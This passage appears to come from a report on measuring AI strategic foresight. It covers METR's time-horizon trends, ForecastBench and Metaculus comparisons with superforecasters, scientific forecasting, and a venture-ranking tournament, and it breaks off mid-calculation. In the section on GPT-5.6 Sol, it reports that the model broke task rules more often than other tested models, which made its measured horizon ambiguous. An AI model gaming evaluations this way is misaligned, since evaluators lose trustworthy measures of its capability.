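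Errors in the human times have less effect on the trend. METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time.

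If METR's strongest contractors took the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this possible bias.

### How long until a month-long horizon?

A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. Since log₂ 13.9 is 3.8, an agent with a month-long horizon is 3.8 doublings away. Counting from February 2026, the three doubling times give very different dates:

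| Trend fitted to models from | Days to a month-long horizon | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.8 × 196 = 745 | Early 2028 |
| 2023 | 3.8 × 131 = 498 | Mid-2027 |
| 2024 | 3.8 × 89 = 338 | Early 2027 |

Starting the trend line in 2019 rather than 2024 changes the forecast by more than a year, and the data alone can't show which start is better. The line from 2019 covers more time but mixes models trained in quite different ways, since developers began training models to reason at length only in 2024. The line from 2024 reflects current methods but uses few models and could be the result of a one-off jump, like the leap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on planning problems.

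The current time horizon is just as uncertain. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it would reach a month in 22 months from a true value of 5 hours, or in 6 months from 66 hours.

The required success rate matters even more. The horizon at 80% success is 1.2 hours, so it must double about seven times to reach a month. At the same rate, that takes about 31 months and moves the date to autumn 2028. This assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, and METR reports that the two trends are very similar.

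Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also reflect unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI directly from models' successes and failures. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was in this flat stretch in 2023, so part of the rapid growth in time horizons since then may have required little improvement in ability.

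Nobody knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks longer than those in METR's suite, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship will stay as it is. Models could reach a month-long horizon sooner than the trend predicts if difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, or much later if it climbs more steeply.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 of the longest time horizon that would be reached by the end of that year. The median prediction was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that the horizon would stay below about 15. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours. Within about a month of the forecast, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and by May it had measured a model at 16 hours or more.

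### Exponential growth or a plateau?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. A sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off, while an exponential curve has no upper limit. The fit placed the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at June 6, 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing.

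Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation. In their second model, an AI system's horizon is a product of two technologies:

Horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is a language model's ability without special training in reasoning, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. The product can keep growing quickly after base ability levels off because reasoning is then improving rapidly. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then begins to level off.

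On this account, past growth looked exponential because each new breakthrough arrived as the gains from the previous one were running out. If so, the disagreement is about whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, and fitting a curve to past data can't settle that. Ge and colleagues offer their model as a plausible alternative and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

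METR prefers an exponential curve because it fits the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. It rejects a logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

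The two groups reached opposite conclusions partly because they measured error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting 8 minutes instead of 4 counts as much as predicting 8 hours instead of 4. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple sigmoid to the horizon itself and minimised the squared error. In minutes, predicting 8 instead of 4 adds 16 to the total, while missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256. Their sigmoid therefore depends mostly on the newest models, and its much smaller error (27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential) is weak evidence about which curve better describes the whole period. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their two-part model has more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

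Later measurements rule out the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for the fitted curve is June 2025. The best model METR had measured by then, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about an hour and a half, so the curve should level off at roughly three to four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already 289 minutes (4.8 hours) in December 2025, a month after the newest model in Ge and colleagues' data. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the estimate's confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours, and even the lower end is about double the sigmoid's ceiling.

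The two-part model is harder to reject because it diverges from METR's exponential only in July 2026, and METR's chart of the older suite ended in May. But horizons had exceeded both curves by then. If horizons had doubled every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025, they would have reached only about six hours in July, half METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

Claude Mythos Preview's result is too imprecise to show which of METR's growth rates is right. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours on the larger suite, a doubling time of 131 days predicts about 13 hours by early May 2026, and one of 196 days predicts between 9 and 10 hours. Both predictions are within the result's confidence interval. The measurements show that the horizon had not levelled off by the spring of 2026, but they don't show how fast it was growing.

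### Why the measurement is failing

METR needs some tasks that an agent usually completes and others that it usually fails to locate the agent's 50% point. The best agents now complete so many of the longest tasks that the suite can barely set an upper limit on their horizons. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and Metavert counts only five of at least 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. Since May 2026, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

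The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. When METR enlarged the suite, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. METR calculates that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. In any set of noisy estimates, the longest are likely to be too long, which would inflate the horizons of the best agents. By one rough method, correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

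The suite has so few long tasks that a handful of results can change a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model might have seen those tasks in training. When METR left them out, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine learning research tasks. Contamination probably doesn't explain the drop, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model does well on similar work elsewhere.

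Results on the easiest tasks also affect the estimate. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had strictly improved. A few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. Without those failures the curve can drop more steeply, so the 50% horizon gets shorter while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours. METR also tried about ten other reasonable ways of fitting the curve, and the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

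Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the task suite is exhausted only at the 50% success level and still has plenty of room at 80% or 95%. A stricter standard would also be more useful to anyone who has to rely on an AI's work. But the 80% horizon is more sensitive to the choice of curve, since some alternative curves double it, and METR would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

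### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later in 2026, it had a different problem. The model broke the rules of the tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. Its horizon depends on how those runs count:

| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
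| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method has a flaw. Counting the runs as failures probably gives too low a figure, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The first estimate is almost four doublings short of a month-long horizon, while the third is at least a month.

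METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a sensible way to assess one model, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result can't also be evidence that the trend continued.

### METR's update of November 2026

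METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents its newer evaluations of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, describes a chart that includes some tasks far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for work that a program can check.

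Progress was weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A likely reason, Newsroom America reports, is that developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). That training is harder where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

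But models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated the best test designs from a year earlier as clearly below its bar, while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". METR has no time horizon for this kind of work, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends in it to remain hard to establish.

### What software horizons imply for strategy

METR's tasks are closer to strategic work than formal planning problems are. The agent has to work out which actions are possible, find out what the code does, and change its approach when a repair fails. This takes planning and some ability to respond to results, and growth in time horizons is good evidence that agents have become better at both. It also shows that they can recover from mistakes, since an agent that never repaired its errors would seldom finish a task with hundreds of steps.

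METR's tasks also leave out other parts of strategy, as METR acknowledged from the start. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the original paper's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the goal can be and how many value judgments the agent has to make. No task involves cooperating or competing with anyone. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. A firm deciding whether to enter a rival's market faces all of these difficulties. The rival may cut its prices, the firm may run out of money, and it can't undo its entry the way an agent can undo a faulty change to a program.

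Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That goes too far, because much knowledge work consists of long technical tasks with checkable results. The conclusion is more persuasive for strategic tasks, where most of the difficulty comes from conditions that METR left out.

METR's broader research gives some reason to think the trend could extend beyond software. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, though from very different levels, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model could therefore have a 12-hour horizon for software and a horizon of minutes for negotiation. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

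Even if the trend is steady, human time may be a poor scale for measuring AI progress on strategy. In software, tasks that take an expert longer are usually harder for an AI too. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI difficulty for video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Strategic decisions seem likely to be another exception. An executive may decide in ten minutes to enter a market, while a consultant may spend three months on a report about it, but the shorter time doesn't make the decision easier.

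The 50% standard suits software because the results are easy to check. If a program can test them, a company can discard the failures and use the rest. A model whose strategies fail half the time is much less useful when nobody can tell in advance which ones will fail.

METR's method also depends on timing people who succeed at the task. To place market entry on the same scale, METR would have to find experts who had entered markets successfully and then separate good judgment from luck. It might take years to establish whether an entry had succeeded.

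## ForecastBench and the prediction of world events

Foresight is easier to measure than most strategic work because a forecaster can answer hundreds of questions that events later settle, so luck matters less than it does in judging a single decision. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Its most disputed result appeared in July 2026, in the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

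### How the benchmark works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is designed to rule out contamination by testing forecasts of events that have not yet happened. A new round opens every two weeks, and each round now has 500 yes-or-no questions.

Half of ForecastBench's questions are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from data series such as conflict counts, economic statistics and share prices. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its average over the previous year. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. On the main leaderboard, AI systems may use any tools or harness, and each market question comes with the site's own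 forecast from about ten days before the deadline.

The human baseline dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered a random sample of 200 questions. The institute scores the median forecast of each group.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared distance between a forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

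Brier score = (f − o)²

One ForecastBench question asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if she does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If the true probability of an event is p, a forecast of f can expect to score:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

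The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's error. It is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event. When p is 0.8, even a forecaster who knew the true probability would average 0.16. A score therefore depends on the questions as well as on the forecaster.

Raw scores on ForecastBench can't be compared directly between the superforecasters of 2024 and the AI systems of 2026, because the two groups answered entirely different questions. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.10 on questions where the market price scores 0.12, and another scores 0.06 on questions where the market price scores 0.04. Lower scores are better, but the second forecaster's score is lower only because the questions were easier. ForecastBench subtracts the market's score from each, which gives −0.02 and +0.02, so the first forecaster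 ranks higher.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's skill and a question's difficulty. AI models that took part in several rounds link the questions of 2024 to those of 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw scores. The institute accepts that the link to 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

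### From a clear human lead to likely parity

Superforecasters clearly led the first comparison. Karger and colleagues reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.096 for them, 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of 17 language models. Claude had access to the market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports an adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. But GPT-4.5 owed some of its position to copying market prices. Its answers to market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and it repeated the exact price in 26 of 122 cases.

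The institute then let outside teams enter, and specialised systems moved ahead of its own runs of GPT-5 and other models. A company called Cassi built the one that led in July 2026. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described how an earlier version worked:

1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them.
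2. It retrieves current information and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models, then o3 and GPT-5, each make a forecast.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and settles on a final probability.
5. If a market question's price differs a lot from that probability, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

The last step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the 0.017 gap that then separated it from the superforecasters. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tied with Cassi using a much simpler method. It gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, web search and a programming tool, and averaged eight forecasts.

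By July 2026 Cassi had refined how its system gathers and combines information, and the system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many concern one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up numbers and calculating how often something has happened before.

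### What the p-values mean

The institute claims that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It tested the hypothesis that each system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put Cassi at least this far behind 41% of the time, so its result is no reason to think they differ. The xAI and Google DeepMind results support the claim less strongly, because equally accurate systems would do that badly only about one time in seven.

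A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that the sample is too small to separate them. ForecastBench has few human forecasts. Dominus found that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been settled by August 2026, and those 57 make up half of their overall score. To show that two forecasters are equally good, researchers would have to choose in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then rule out anything larger.

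The institute qualified its claim with "likely" in the title, noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and said that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Parity also leaves open whether AI will go much further. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think people are already close to the limit set by the events' own uncertainty, the p(1 − p) term in the formula above. AI systems had just matched superforecasters in July 2026, which is consistent with both their view and the view that AI will keep improving.

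### A test of trend extrapolation

The institute had published three projections of when AI would match superforecasters, each made by extending a straight line fitted to the best models' scores. They are a rare chance to check trend extrapolation against what happened.

| Published | Gap in Brier score | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.020 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
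| January 2026 | 0.017 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026 | 0.017 | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |

If AI reached parity in July 2026, the first two projected dates were four months too late and the third was eight months too late. The third projection was the most recent and used the most data, but it was the least accurate. It followed two months in which the best AI score had barely changed. All three intervals include July 2026, but each spans about two years, which made that likely.

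The choice of scale also affected the date. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the Brier Index, defined as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. Steady progress on one scale is uneven on the other, so a straight line through the same models' index scores put parity in May 2027 instead of March. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that a straight line suits one scale better than the other.

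The projections and the July result also use different standards. The projections estimated when the trend line would reach the superforecasters' score, while the July announcement required only that the difference be too small to detect. A system can meet that second standard earlier, particularly when the human sample is small, so actual parity may have come closer to November than the announcement suggests.

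Even so, the straight-line extrapolation did much better than some informed forecasts. Bastani and colleagues opened their October 2025 post with a disagreement between the forecaster Nate Silver, who expected parity in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it in one or two. Extrapolating from computing power instead of time worked less well. Karger and colleagues had estimated that a model would match superforecasters after about 6.5 × 10²⁶ training operations, but the top of their confidence interval was nearly 900 times the bottom.

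### Whether the human baseline is fair

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in how they compare with AI, published the most detailed criticism. *Not So Fast* objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems keep improving. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work.

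The complaint that the superforecasters worked alone is only partly right. Karger and colleagues gave them nine days, and about halfway through let them see one another's forecasts, read the reasons and discuss each question. But an average of eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment normally uses at least 16. The complaint about updating is stronger. Today's superforecasters might also do better than those of 2024 because they can use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

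Good Judgment had warned earlier, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, against reading too much into the leaderboard. It noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by mid-April as more questions were settled. Those results covered only dataset questions. The July claim is better supported because it uses the main leaderboard, which also includes market questions and lists a system only after 50 days of results.

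A forecaster could approach some market questions with sports or climate statistics, even though the institute values market questions for covering unusual events. Good Judgment cites two such questions, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline, but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment expects a one-off round to go out of date just as quickly. It wants a continuing contest, with updates and questions from people who have real decisions to make.

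### Systems that see the market price

A forecaster who just repeats the market price does well on ForecastBench. Dominus calculated that this strategy would earn a Brier Index of 70.93 on market questions in August 2026. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but three-quarters of leaderboard entries scored 70.93 or lower.

Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 for their leads over the market without the correction. Dominus thinks it fair to leave out the correction for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This reason is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were the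 baseline from the start. The institute named Cassi because Cassi already led on much of the same data, so the evidence for its lead is probably overstated.

The superforecasters also saw the price for every market question, and some of their written reasons refer to it. The objection is therefore that both sides' scores include information that neither produced, not that AI systems had an unfair advantage.

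How well a model can forecast without the market price is harder to establish. The institute ran its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median index on market questions was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is hardly better than always answering 50%. These models had no news or tools, so the result doesn't show how Cassi would do without the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus Research, found that leading language models added almost no information to the price across 25 rounds, while the superforecasters added at least ten times as much.

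The *Financial Times* tested a forecasting system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the system matched but did not beat the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI put it below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates. In such a case, forecasting 100% instead of 90% improves a Brier score by only 0.01, but the difference would matter to a trader.

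Some AI traders seem to find mistakes in market prices. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is not typical. Astral Codex Ten attributes such profits partly to speed and diligence, since an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week.

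For strategic work, the dependence on market prices matters more than the ranking. A firm that wants to know whether a rival will start a price war has no prediction market to consult. If a system is accurate mainly because it starts from an accurate market price, its ForecastBench score is weak evidence of how well it would advise that firm.

### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids several of these problems. Its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as AI systems, or bots, in the same season, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. Unlike ForecastBench's questions, some of these ask for a number or a choice among several outcomes. One question in spring 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

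Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on other questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
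| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | About −7 to 6 |

The most recent result is in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The interval in the table follows from those two numbers.

The season at the end of 2024 shows why the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence of equality. The professionals' lead that season was not significant (the interval included zero), but they won clearly in both of the following seasons. The spring 2026 result is stronger evidence of equality because its interval is much narrower and rules out a lead as large as any of the earlier ones. Metaculus still cautions against calling it a tie.

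Individual professionals remain ahead of individual bots. They took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four. Adding more bots to a team doesn't help either, as the summer team of ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

A trend line through the first four seasons would have wrongly predicted a widening gap, because the bots were further behind the professionals in mid-2025 than a year earlier. In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* projected that simple bots, which answer from a single prompt, would beat the professionals around June 2027. It also estimated that a good harness improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Together, these estimates imply that the best bots would match the professionals in about September 2026, close to what the summer comparison found.

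An AI also won an open contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, on September 5, 2026, finishing ahead of hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. In July, according to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. Luck plays a large part in who comes first because the Cup has only about 50 questions, but it doesn't easily explain three AIs in the top five.

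AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers, and the Metaculus results support this better than ForecastBench does. The argument about strategic work changes little whether AI systems are slightly ahead of these forecasters or slightly behind them.

### Forecasting scientific advances

Success at forecasting world events may not extend to every field. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced CUSP, a benchmark of questions built from 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026. The paper tested six language models on results that appeared after their training data ended.

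GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four technical approaches had worked, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49% of the time. No model did better than 53%, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4's predicted dates were nine and a half months too late on average.

One result, which appeared in December 2025, was that certain compounds made opioids relieve pain better in mice without further harming their breathing or hearts. GPT-5.4 had predicted that this would probably not be shown by then, because the finding was so specific, and forecast November 2029 instead.

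The model's reasoning was sensible, because most findings that specific never appear by a given date. But Wu and colleagues started from findings that had appeared, which makes a cautious forecaster look worse than it is. This selection also explains some of the late dates, since every finding was public by March 2026 and a forecaster who allowed for later dates would be late on average. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on results from before its training data ended, no better than on later ones, so the yes-or-no questions seem to measure something other than foresight.

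It is harder to dismiss the study's finding that when models had to propose an approach themselves, their proposals scored between 4.8 and 6.0 out of 10 for feasibility, but at most 3.3 for resemblance to the approach that succeeded. A proposal can be good without resembling the published one, but a firm that wants to anticipate a competitor's next product has to know which of several workable approaches the competitor will take. The models could reach better answers with a search tool limited to earlier publications, although Wu and colleagues found that this did not remove the problem.

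### Questions that nobody has set

Strategists usually need to know what will happen if they take a particular action. The firm considering entering a rival's market should do so only if the chance of a price war is below 80%, and that chance depends on whether it enters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a better measurement.

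A conditional forecast can also mislead. If firms tend to enter markets where the incumbent is already weak, price wars will be rare after entry, but that doesn't mean a strong incumbent would tolerate a newcomer. The institute is experimenting with the strategy computer game Freeciv to separate cause from coincidence, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

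Forecasters also do worse when the past is a poor guide. Most start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances. Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics) that year. This method is least reliable when conditions are changing, which is also when strategy matters most.

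Every benchmark described here supplies the question, along with the date and the rule for deciding the answer. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems asked to write forecasting questions on complex topics assumed data that didn't exist, left it unclear what would count as a yes, and missed the political context that would have made a question useful. Those trials took place before the models of late 2026, and writing better questions may not be hard to teach. Noticing which question matters is harder to test. A firm might get an excellent forecast of whether the incumbent will cut its prices, then fail because nobody thought to ask whether a third company would release a product that made both firms' products obsolete.

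## Predicting which new ventures will raise money

Forecasters usually have no market price to start from when they assess a new venture, so they must rely more on their own judgment than when they answer ForecastBench's market questions. Csaszar and colleagues asked language models, managers and investors which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where people pay in advance for products their creators hope to make. They present the study as a direct test of strategic foresight.

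### How the tournament worked

The 30 projects were American, sought at least $10,000 each, and launched after the training data of all 19 models ended. The evaluators made their predictions over three days from October 31, 2025, while the campaigns were still open. The researchers deposited the predictions publicly before the results came in, which ruled out contamination. Every campaign had already run for at least two weeks, so its result was partly determined, but the evaluators saw only an anonymous summary of about 500 words, which described the product, team and risks and left out the money raised so far.

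Each model compared the 30 projects two at a time. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. Projects were then ranked by how many of their 58 comparisons they won. With this method, the model doesn't have to sort all 30 projects at once, and one odd choice has little effect on the ranking.

The 346 managers, recruited online, also compared projects in pairs, but each compared only three pairs, and the researchers combined their choices into a single ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects themselves. They used printed summaries and worked on camera so that they couldn't use AI.

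To score a ranking, Csaszar and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of projects and d is the gap between a project's predicted and actual place. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and a random one scores 0 on average. With four projects, swapping the top two gives gaps of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Swapping the first and last gives gaps of 3, 0, 0 and 3, and ρ falls to −0.8. Because the gaps are squared, one large mistake lowers ρ more than several small ones.

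### Results

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Typical error in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | 6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% | 7 |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 9 |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 11 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | 12 |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 12 |

The last column is the root mean square of d, which follows from ρ. Most versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, and the average for all 19 models was 0.51. The University of Michigan's announcement, Smelser (2026), *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, gives the best human result as three correct comparisons in five. In the detailed results, it was two in three, so AI's lead was somewhat smaller than the announcement suggests.

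Investors care more about finding the few big successes than about ranking the failures. Csaszar and colleagues therefore also measured how much money each evaluator's top five projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. Twelve evaluators, including the managers at 85%, scored above 83%. All the others scored 50% or less, and the best investor scored 50%.

This measure depends almost entirely on two projects, a control ring for heavy keyboard users ($481,926) and a modular vacuum cleaner ($428,684). Together they raised 78% of the best five projects' total, so anyone who put both in their top five scored at least 78%. The managers' 85% is therefore weak evidence that they, or the models that scored equally well, could predict which projects would raise the most.

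### How certain the models' lead is

Thirty projects is a small sample. A standard approximation, Fisher's transformation, gives a rough confidence interval for a correlation:

1. Convert 0.74 with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which gives 0.95.
2. The standard error on this scale is 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√27, or 0.19.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get 0.57 and 1.33.
4. Convert back with the hyperbolic tangent.

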